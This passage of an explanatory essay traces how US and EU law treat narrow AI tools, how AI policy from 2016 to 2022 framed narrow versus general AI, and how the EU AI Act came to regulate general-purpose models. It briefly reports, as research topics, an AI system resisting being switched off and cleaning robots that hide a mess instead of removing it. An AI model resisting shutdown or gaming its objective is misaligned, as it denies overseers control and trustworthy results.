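In the other sectors, the law also regulates the decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, whether or not a model like LightGBM produced the score. Fair-housing law still applies to landlords who buy a tenant-screening report, and a public agency must generally give notice and a chance to be heard before it cuts off welfare benefits. Wang and colleagues argue that common principles of this sort suit narrow tools because these tools all help people make decisions about other people, and so raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability.

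Unlike EU law, American law doesn't need a list of high-risk uses or a definition of AI. But most of it applies after the harm has occurred. To bring a claim, a job applicant has to suspect that software rejected her, find a lawyer and obtain data that the employer or vendor holds. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 also doesn't forbid a tool that rejects people at random if it rejects every group at the same rate.

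It is less clear how far these laws reach the company that made the tool. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, a software vendor, as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. Enforcement also depends on politics. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact lawsuits because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

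New York City goes further than these general laws and regulates automated hiring tools themselves. An employer there must have an independent auditor check a tool for bias before using it, and must publish a summary of the results.

### Why a narrow tool can be tested

The EU and American approaches both depend on being able to measure what the tool does. Wang and colleagues write that this is possible for task-specific systems because their evaluations have a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results. They argue that evaluations of general-purpose models lack all three.

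The CV tool can illustrate each property, with invented figures throughout. The company trained the tool on past applications and set aside 2,000 others for testing. For each of these, it knows whether recruiters invited the applicant to an interview. It has the tool shortlist 500 of the 2,000.

| Invented test data | Applications | Invited by recruiters | Shortlisted by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
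| Women | 1,000 | 180 | 210 |
| Men | 1,000 | 220 | 290 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 500 |

The tool has one clear purpose, to find the applicants whom recruiters would have invited. If the company decided before the test that the shortlist must include at least 75 per cent of them, the tool passes, because its shortlist includes 320 of the 400, or 80 per cent. A random shortlist of the same length would include about 100.

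The same data can reveal disparate impact. The tool selects 21 per cent of women and 29 per cent of men, and

0.21 / 0.29 ≈ 0.72,

which is below four-fifths. The recruiters' own ratio was 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82, just above it. The tool has therefore widened a gap that already existed, even though it met its accuracy target.

The company says the tool is for three kinds of call-centre job and for CVs in German or English, so a tester can check all six combinations. In the smallest, English-language applications for team-leader jobs, the tool found only 18 (60 per cent) of the 30 people recruiters invited. The company can improve the tool, or it can remove that combination from the stated purpose and tell employers not to use the tool for it. Thirty is a small number, so it would be sensible to collect more applications first.

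**Reproducible results.** If the company gives a second laboratory the same model, settings and 2,000 applications, the laboratory should also count 320. If the laboratory collects 2,000 new applications from the same kinds of employer, again with 400 invitations, chance will change the result a little. The standard error of each estimate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.028. Two honest tests should therefore usually agree to within about 6 percentage points. A second result of 78 per cent would support the company's claim, while 65 per cent would suggest that something was wrong with the first test or that the new applicants were different.

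Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even task-specific evaluation has technical and institutional problems. An obvious one here is the choice of target, because the test measures agreement with past recruiters, who may have chosen poorly. An employer presumably wants people who will be good at answering the phone, and nobody can tell from this data how the 1,600 applicants who weren't interviewed would have done.

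A test of the tool also doesn't show how people will use it. Boine and Rolnick point out that a system like this usually produces only a score to support a human decision, and much of the harm can come from people trusting the score too much. A recruiter who treats the shortlist as a suggestion will produce different outcomes from one who uses the same software but never opens another CV.

### When people change the purpose

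A system with a narrow capability can be used for more than one purpose. An employer with a tool for scoring job applicants' CVs could run it on the CVs of current staff and dismiss those with the lowest scores. The tool would still produce scores, but nobody has tested whether they relate to how well current staff do their jobs.

The AI Act deals with this partly through the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. The provider must consider such misuse when it assesses risks, and could respond by warning employers against using the tool to score current staff or by making it reject staff files. The employer must follow the provider's instructions. EU data-protection law may also apply, since it forbids organisations from collecting personal data for one purpose and then processing it for an incompatible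 one.

Under Article 25, *Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, someone who changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. If an employer buys the CV adviser from the table above and uses its match scores to rank applicants, the employer takes on the duties described above, and the original company is no longer the provider of that specific system. The same transfer occurs when someone puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. In the 2021 proposal, the rule on changes of purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk.

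*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that companies must work out in advance which modifications will trigger new obligations. An employer that triggers them may struggle to comply, because it has to document training data it has never seen and test a model it didn't build. The original company must normally cooperate and share the necessary information, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 puts responsibility on the party that chose the use, which seems fair, but that party may be the least able to meet the requirements.

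An authority can't easily find out either, because the CV adviser isn't in the database of high-risk systems and the applicants whom the employer ranks with it may not know it exists.

### Tools that do not work

Sometimes a tool works badly even when an employer uses it exactly as intended. Boine and Rolnick mention Amazon's experimental CV tool, which Reuters reported on in 2018. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers corrected this fault but couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. According to Reuters, it also often recommended unqualified people, and the company abandoned it.

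Testing against a stated purpose can reveal both kinds of fault. The EU requires such testing before sale, but only for high-risk systems, and it sets no minimum accuracy for a CV tool. The provider chooses its own measure and threshold, and an authority that disagrees has to argue that they were inappropriate for the purpose.

For systems that aren't on the list, buyers have to rely mainly on ordinary commercial law, which also takes purpose into account. Boine and Rolnick describe a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers wouldn't have cared, but this one wanted the pony for competitions with a height limit, so it was unfit for that purpose. An employer who bought a useless CV-screening tool might get its money back on similar grounds. The applicants the tool rejected were not party to the sale, so they would need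 a different legal claim.

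## What AI policy attended to between 2016 and 2022

A CV-screening tool has a fixed purpose, so it suits rules that depend on a product's stated use. Uuk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people concerned with the EU's AI Act had focused primarily on fixed-purpose applications, and that broadly capable systems needed more study. They made this claim about the focus of attention as background at the start of their paper, and did not support it with a count of documents, meetings or laws.

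The policy documents of the period allow a rough check of the claim. Uuk and colleagues treat "fixed-purpose" and "narrow" as synonyms, so the claim could be right in one sense and wrong in the other. For example, a government could expect AI to become very broad and still prefer to regulate each use separately. Most official writers of the time also used "general AI" to mean AGI, so a committee could discuss general AI at length without considering anything like ChatGPT.

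### Narrow and general AI in official reports

In October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, defined both categories in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Narrow AI was AI that addresses specific application areas, such as strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI was a "notional future" system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Like the older vocabulary, these definitions left out broad systems that fall short of human ability.

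The Council saw a "broad chasm" between Narrow AI and General AI. Each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to expand narrow solutions into general ones had made little progress. The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. The officials who signed the covering letter thought General AI was very unlikely to arrive within 20 years.

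The Council therefore concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". This was partly because such AI was distant, but the Council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. This is a good argument for policies that help in both cases, but a weaker one against policies that are useful only if broad systems are coming, such as a duty to test a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

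The National Science and Technology Council also knew how unreliable forecasts were. It cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had expected General AI within the next 20 years. So it recommended that one of its own subcommittees should monitor progress and report to senior officials, that the government should watch developments abroad, and that companies should tell the government if important milestones were near. Researchers at its workshops and meetings had suggested three kinds of milestone:

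- one system that handles a broader range of less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine housecleaning a person can
- one method that works for applications that previously needed several
- a solution to a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned from one task to others

The Council's example of transfer learning was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, write verse and answer questions after seeing a few examples in a prompt. It had obvious weaknesses, but it arguably met the Council's milestones for a single method and for transfer learning.

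A month before the Council, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) had taken a similar view of the technology. A panel of 17 experts wrote it for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project at Stanford University. The panel looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, healthcare, education and entertainment. It found no "general purpose" AI and no imminent threat to humankind. AI systems shared some underlying research, but each application took years of specialised work.

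The panel concluded from this that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between domains. It thought different industries would need their own rules instead.

The panel noticed one difficulty with this approach. Programmers often build software from ready-made components that come from several vendors and are fairly independent of any application. The panel considered it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every developer of such components to the standards that the most critical uses require, but it was also reluctant to allow unregulated components into safety-critical products. It described this trade-off without resolving it. A general-purpose model that hundreds of companies build into their own products raises the same problem on a larger scale.

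In Britain, a House of Lords committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), uses "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it explicitly states otherwise. The committee explained that recent progress had come in narrow AI, which would probably affect people's lives most, while AGI had seen "little to no progress". The report opens with an imagined day in the near future, with products that each do one job: a phone alarm analyses its owner's sleep, an app helps a child revise for an exam, software speeds up the reading of a chest x-ray, and a bank's computer blocks a suspicious payment.

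The committee contrasted superintelligence with the real opportunities and risks of AI, which it called "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The risks it examined included autonomous weapons, fake video and criminal misuse. It proposed five ethical principles, advised against AI-specific regulation for the time being, and wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors.

A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published a short paper on the definition of AI in April 2019. The group described general AI as able to perform most activities that people can do, and narrow AI as able to perform one or a few specific tasks. It classified the systems then in use as narrow. The obstacles it listed to general AI included giving machines common-sense reasoning, self-awareness and the ability to define their own purpose. Self-awareness is an odd item on this list,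 because a system doesn't need a mind to perform many different tasks.

The same experts published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on the same day. They set out seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness, which apply to both narrow and general AI. They also wrote briefly about possible longer-term concerns, which they thought worth assessing regularly. In a footnote, they gave AGI and superintelligence as examples and added that many people considered these unrealistic.

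The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) moved from principles to proposed legislation. Under its proposal, an AI application would generally be high-risk only if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in its particular use. A hospital's appointment-scheduling system would normally not be high-risk, because scheduling itself poses little risk. Some uses, including recruitment, would be high-risk in any sector. The White Paper had no category for general AI, and the Commission's 2021 proposal also focused on use.

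American policy makers took a similar approach in November 2020, when Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, gave federal agencies guidance on regulating AI in the private sector. Memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), uses a definition of AI that Congress had enacted in 2018. The definition covers, among other things, any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when it receives data, and none of its five parts limits how many tasks a system can do. But the memorandum limits its focus to "narrow" or "weak" AI that performs "domain-specific or specialized tasks".

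This leaves the status of a model like GPT-3 unclear. Such a model satisfies the statutory definition but isn't specific to any domain. A product that uses GPT-3 only to write advertisements has a specialised task, so the memorandum seems to cover that product but perhaps not the model inside it. OpenAI had been giving outside developers access to GPT-3 for several months by then.

The restriction probably had little practical effect, because Vought mostly urged agencies to hold back from regulating. He told them to avoid needless burdens on innovation, reject an excessively precautionary approach, and check whether existing rules were already enough. The memorandum's wording is still good evidence of what the White House meant by AI, four years after its science council had recommended watching for broader systems.

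### What the counts show

Half a dozen official documents are a small sample, and all of them come from the United States, Britain or the EU. Two groups of researchers reviewed larger sets of ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) found 84 and sorted their content into 11 principles. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard (2020) chose 36 prominent documents and identified eight themes, each containing more specific principles.

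| Subject | Share of Jobin's 84 documents | Share of Fjeld's 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Safety or avoidance of harm | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Long-term effects | No separate category | 33% |

The figures for the two reviews aren't strictly comparable because their categories differ. Long-term effects, for example, is one of Fjeld's specific principles, while the other entries in her column are whole themes. Still, the leading subjects in both reviews are the ones that come up when software helps decide who gets a loan or a job.

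Even the 33 per cent figure overstates the interest in advanced AI, because a guideline could qualify by asking developers to consider how their work affects society over time, without mentioning AGI. Jobin's review has no separate category for superintelligence, but some guidelines may still have raised the subject, since a warning about it might have been classed under avoidance of harm.

Another problem with using these counts to support the claim about fixed-purpose systems is that fairness and privacy are relevant to a chatbot as well as to a credit-scoring model. A guideline that covers both may apply to every kind of AI, whatever systems it was written for. The reviews show that advanced AI was a minor topic in these guidelines, but not that the guidelines were only about narrow systems.

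Other researchers counted the projects that were trying to build AGI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 in 37 countries in 2020, though a more thorough search may account for part of the increase. Many were small, but the largest in 2017 included DeepMind and OpenAI.

The House of Lords committee could have accepted every entry in Baum's survey and still thought AGI remote, because the number of projects doesn't show how much progress they have made. But the surveys do show that policy makers had AGI projects to examine. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, was already pursuing AGI openly and with a lot of money when most official documents were treating AI as a collection of specialised tools.

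### Reasons for the focus

Policy writers in 2016 had good reason to concentrate on narrow systems, because those were the systems in use. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for people. But a program that could label photographs more accurately than a person still couldn't do unrelated tasks, such as translating a sentence.

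People had also begun to document the harm that some narrow systems did. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in some parts of the United States used its scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. The journalists compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score.

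Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants did reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how they fit together. Suppose *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of those flagged as risky who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is then

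*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

In the Broward data, *p* was about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. Imagine a score that treats both groups alike in the other respects, with *v* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.35. It would wrongly flag about 45 per cent of the Black defendants who don't reoffend and 28 per cent of the white ones. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and no improvement in the software short of near-perfect prediction will remove the choice. (The data also record who was arrested or charged again, which may differ from who committed a crime.)

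Researchers could argue about COMPAS with such precision because it had one task and public records showed whether its predictions were correct. This probably also drew attention to narrow systems, because anyone with the data could check the finding, and no comparable test was possible for a general system that did not exist.

Face analysis offered similar evidence. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 an American government laboratory tested programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Many produced false matches for Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a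 Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a face-recognition program wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security video.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model gave higher risk scores to claimants without Dutch nationality. Over the years, officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

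The software was only one cause of this. The authorities read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit after a minor mistake, and for years officials and courts failed to correct the results. A fairer model would have changed which parents were checked, but not the repayment rule. The full scandal also emerged too late to have influenced the reports of 2016 and 2018, though it was recent when the Commission proposed the AI Act.

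Another reason was the belief that general AI was far off. The National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half the researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, while other experts' estimates ran from 2030 to several centuries. President Obama was relaxed about the prospect in an interview with *Wired*. Part of the interview appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Obama thought it prudent to consider benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do.

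Forecasters and officials, however, were asking about human-level AI. A forecast that a machine will be able to do everything a person can by 2040 doesn't predict when a machine will be able to do many things, some well and others badly. OpenAI published GPT-3 only four years after Obama's interview, and nobody had to revise an AGI forecast because of it.

Government agencies would have been inclined to focus on fixed-purpose systems regardless of the forecasts, because each agency is responsible for a sector. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel listed some American examples. The Food and Drug Administration deals with medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration with drones, the Federal Trade Commission with consumer products, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with automated trading. Such agencies start from how a technology is used. The aviation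 agency could write its 2016 rule for small drones without knowing what else the drones' software could do. The rule covered aircraft under 55 pounds and required flights to be in daylight, at no more than 400 feet, and within sight of a licensed operator.

Unlike the others, this reason concerns purpose rather than capability. Once broad models arrived, the belief that all deployed AI was narrow was no longer true, but aviation officials were still responsible for regulating only aviation.

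### The dispute over near-term and long-term AI

Some people thought governments were neglecting advanced AI, while others thought it was already getting too much attention. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called these groups "futurists" and "presentists". He traced their recent quarrel to deep learning, which had made AI more useful and had made more ambitious predictions plausible, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which had brought the possible dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience.

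The replies were often sharp. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that worry about superintelligence distracted people from the discrimination that companies were already building into their software. Andrew Ng compared such worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away wasn't worth attention. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that AI that far away could be worth attention.

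The same disagreement appeared in the 2016 public responses to the White House, some of which MIRI published. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs. Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked for research on four problems, including how to stop a learning system from resisting being switched off.

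The positions were closer than the rhetoric suggests. The same scientific society that dismissed superintelligence also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and it warned that automated systems could make decisions too fast for people to supervise. MIRI, for its part, welcomed the National Science and Technology Council's report as "very promising", even though the Council had ruled out letting long-term concerns drive policy. In 2016, many of those most worried about advanced AI were asking mainly for research. (MIRI picked out responses about safety and long-term outcomes, so they can't show how common each opinion was among all 161.)

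Baum attributed much of the dispute to different starting points. Some futurists wanted to build general intelligence, which had been the field's original ambition. Others began with the ethical principle that all lives have equal value, including future lives, which could far outnumber those of people alive today. On this view, even a small chance that AI will determine humanity's future deserves a great deal of attention. Presentists began with existing AI, either because doing so made for better science or because that AI was already affecting people. Baum remarked that the belief in equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to give racial bias a low priority.

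He proposed that both sides stop arguing over dates and focus instead on the division between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Futurists and presentists who cared about society could then work together in three areas. They could persuade more AI researchers to take responsibility for the effects of their work, on the assumption that such habits would last as the technology changed. They could support technical research useful for both simple and advanced systems, such as work on cleaning robots that learn to hide a mess instead of removing it. And they could support policies that would help in both cases, for example by bringing more AI experts into government.

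The proposal is most convincing on expertise. An official who has learned to question a vendor's claims about a credit-scoring model is better prepared to question claims about a language model. The proposal is less convincing on legislation, where Baum suggested that lawmakers could keep rules relevant by phrasing them generally, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". A court could hardly apply such a general rule. Parliamentary time and research money are also limited, so people who agree that both problems matter may still have to argue over which comes first.

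Baum's two categories, like the official reports, leave out broad systems that are well short of human-level AI. In his account, near-term AI is narrow, and long-term AI is general, superintelligent or otherwise transformative. He expected that what was long-term in 2018 would one day be near-term. But the first broad systems to arrive were of the kind his categories left out, and the dispute had given neither side much reason to prepare for them.

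### Exceptions

Some documents of the period took advanced AI more seriously. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. Five are about longer-term issues. One of these warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagree about them. Another calls for strict safety measures for systems that can improve themselves. The other 18 cover more familiar subjects such as research funding, privacy and transparency.

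The Asilomar principles had no legal force. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but its resolution imposed no duties on developers. Still, the principles show that a prominent group of researchers was willing to address present and future concerns in one document, as Baum later recommended.

The British government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 is a more significant exception because it set out official policy. The government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want. It assigned its Office for AI to coordinate how departments assess such risks. This was a clear change from the House of Lords committee's position three years earlier, and it came more than a year before ChatGPT.

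British ministers had accepted that very broad AI might be dangerous, but this had little influence on their plans for regulation at first. In July 2022 the government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply a set of common principles according to how and where people used it.

### How far the claim holds

The claim is well supported for 2016 to 2020 as a statement about capability. The House of Lords committee and Vought explicitly limited their subject to narrow AI, and the Stanford panel and the EU's experts believed that no other kind was in use. The claim also holds as a statement about purpose for most proposals for binding rules. The clearest case is the White Paper, under which a system's sector and use would determine its legal treatment.

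Policymakers focused on narrow AI, but they also considered AGI and decided that it could wait. The National Science and Technology Council defined General AI, considered its dangers and recommended monitoring, and the EU's experts advised regular assessment of long-term concerns. The ethics guidelines were less focused on narrow AI, because most of their principles apply to AI of any kind.

The main omission from AI policy in this period was general-purpose systems that fall short of AGI. Uuk and colleagues observe that the term "general purpose AI system" was rarely used before work began on the AI Act. In 2018, a policy maker who wanted to discuss such a system still had only the terms "narrow" and "general".

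The claim is weaker for the end of the period. Uuk and colleagues themselves compare a definition of general-purpose systems that EU governments agreed on in 2022 with alternatives from five other groups of authors, nearly all from the same year. People working on the AI Act were arguing about these systems by then, though they had spent much more time on the list of high-risk uses.

Policy attention shifted quickly once chatbots became popular. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had used "AI" to mean narrow AI. Six years later, another Lords committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far" towards the safety of high-stakes AI (House of Lords, 2024).

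## How general-purpose AI became a legal category

General-purpose AI became a legal category in the EU because the AI Act relied on intended purpose and some systems didn't have one. OpenAI had published GPT-3 ten months before the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but none of the proposal's articles dealt with models like it. Legislators spent almost three years deciding who should be responsible for them.

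If OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 in Europe under the 2021 proposal without naming any use, it would have had no high-risk duties, because it didn't intend the model for any use on the high-risk list. A customer that built a CV-screening tool on GPT-3 would have become the provider of a high-risk system and taken on those duties. The proposal mentioned "pre-trained models" only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The Commission wrote there that suppliers of such models should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that relied on them.

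Even the proposal's definition of AI assumed that somebody had chosen a goal, since it covered software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Boine and Rolnick contrast this with the European Parliament's June 2023 version, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and so fits a chatbot more easily. They attribute the gap in the proposal to path dependence, since the Commission had carried over the approach of its February 2020 White Paper. They also write that European policymakers recognised the gap after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the national governments had started work on the problem a year earlier.

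### The Council's change of mind

The Act needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote. Member states chair the Council in six-month turns, and the country chairing it drafts compromise texts.

In November 2021, Slovenia proposed an article under which putting a "general purpose AI system" on the market would not, by itself, bring the system under the Act. Anyone who then supplied or used it for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider. The article applied the same rule to open-source software.

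The exemption was consistent with the Act's reasoning that if the risk comes from the use, the party that chooses the use should answer for it. Google and Microsoft lobbied to put responsibility on that party, as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory documented in 2023. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* magazine later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 wasn't in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The American government warned the EU that suppliers of general-purpose systems would find risk-management duties burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

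Supporters of inclusion, such as the Future of Life Institute, replied that the exemption put the duties on the wrong companies. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, warns that responsibility for safety could fall on nobody, or on parties unable to carry it out.

A small firm that builds a CV tool on a large company's language model is in much the same position as the employer who repurposes a CV adviser. The firm can test the tool for bias, but it can't retrain the model. The large company can, but it doesn't know that anyone is using the model to rank job applicants. Each side in the debate was right about the limits of the company it wanted to protect, which is a good argument for giving both companies some duties.

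France took over the chair in January 2022, and in May it proposed nearly the opposite of the Slovenian text. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

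Under the French draft, a system's classification would have depended on its possible uses rather than the use its provider intended. These are usually similar for a narrow system, but a language model's possible uses include nearly everything on the high-risk list, from grading exams to assessing asylum claims. The draft would therefore have covered almost every language model, though it might have covered very few if providers had added a sentence to their instructions ruling out high-risk uses.

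The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. It kept the French idea but postponed the details. The Commission would consult, assess the likely effects and then adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems within 18 months of the Act's entry into force.

The Council defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. This definition did not distinguish systems that can do many things from systems that do one thing that is useful in many places. The speech-transcription system from the first section would have qualified because it has customers in many industries, even though it has only one task.

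### Parliament chooses foundation models

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, by which time many of its members had used ChatGPT. It wrote its main new duties for "foundation models", a term that Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had introduced in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" to suggest something unfinished that other people build on.

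The change of term also moved the duties from the system to the model. A developer would owe them whether its customers used the model to screen CVs or to write limericks. Before release, it would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
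- test the model's performance, predictability and security throughout development
- reduce energy use
- write documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model
- register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative models would also have to add safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) at Stanford checked ten models against 12 of the draft requirements and gave each model up to four points per requirement. The totals ranged from 5 to 36 out of 48. BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, scored highest. Because the researchers could grade only what developers had published, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than poor practice. But much of the draft law was about disclosure, so secrecy was also a reason to expect that a developer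 would have trouble complying.

The proposal divided opinion. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations, including Timnit Gebru, had argued in an open letter that general-purpose AI carried risks of its own and that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility with a disclaimer. In June more than 150 executives from European companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed another letter because they feared that heavy compliance costs would drive AI companies and investment out of Europe.

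### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council were close to a compromise that would place light duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on the most capable. France, Germany and Italy then objected. In a joint paper that November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, how it was tested and where it fails.

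The three governments argued on principle that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They also had an industrial reason. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were among the few European companies that trained large language models, and both opposed the duties. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. France had moved far from its own draft of May 2022.

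European companies other than Aleph Alpha and Mistral were also affected. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted legal duties for the largest model developers, since its members would otherwise be responsible for models they hadn't built. Parliament's negotiators also refused to give up binding rules.

The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament got legal duties for model developers, with fines for breaking them. The three governments got much lighter duties for most developers than Parliament had proposed, exemptions for open-source models, and a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

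### What the final Act requires

The final text calls the models it regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that meets this definition qualifies regardless of how its provider supplies it. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product that is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems.

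A product can therefore contain a general-purpose model without being a general-purpose system, as the 21-field loan form from the first section does. Neither category replaces the high-risk list, which is still based on intended purpose.

Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties, with some exceptions:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
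- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

The first two duties don't apply to a model that anyone may freely use, study and modify under an open-source licence, unless the model carries systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can also designate a model as carrying it.

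Article 55 adds duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate each model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave badly. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission's examples of systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

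The chain of companies behind a loan product shows how these rules fit together.

| Company | Position under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a language model and sells access | Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 53, plus Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk |
| Fine-tunes the model on financial documents | Usually not a model provider, unless the change is very large | Usually none as a model provider |
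| Builds a product that scores loan applicants | Provider of a high-risk system | Testing, documentation and risk management for that purpose |
| Uses the product to decide on loans | Deployer | Following the instructions and overseeing the system |

Article 53 only partly solves the problem with the CV tool. The third company in the table is entitled to information about the model's limits, but the first company doesn't have to test how the model treats loan applicants. If the product discriminates, the third company still has to find out and decide what to do. This is much closer to the Slovenian draft than to the French one, except that the developer now has to disclose the model's limits.

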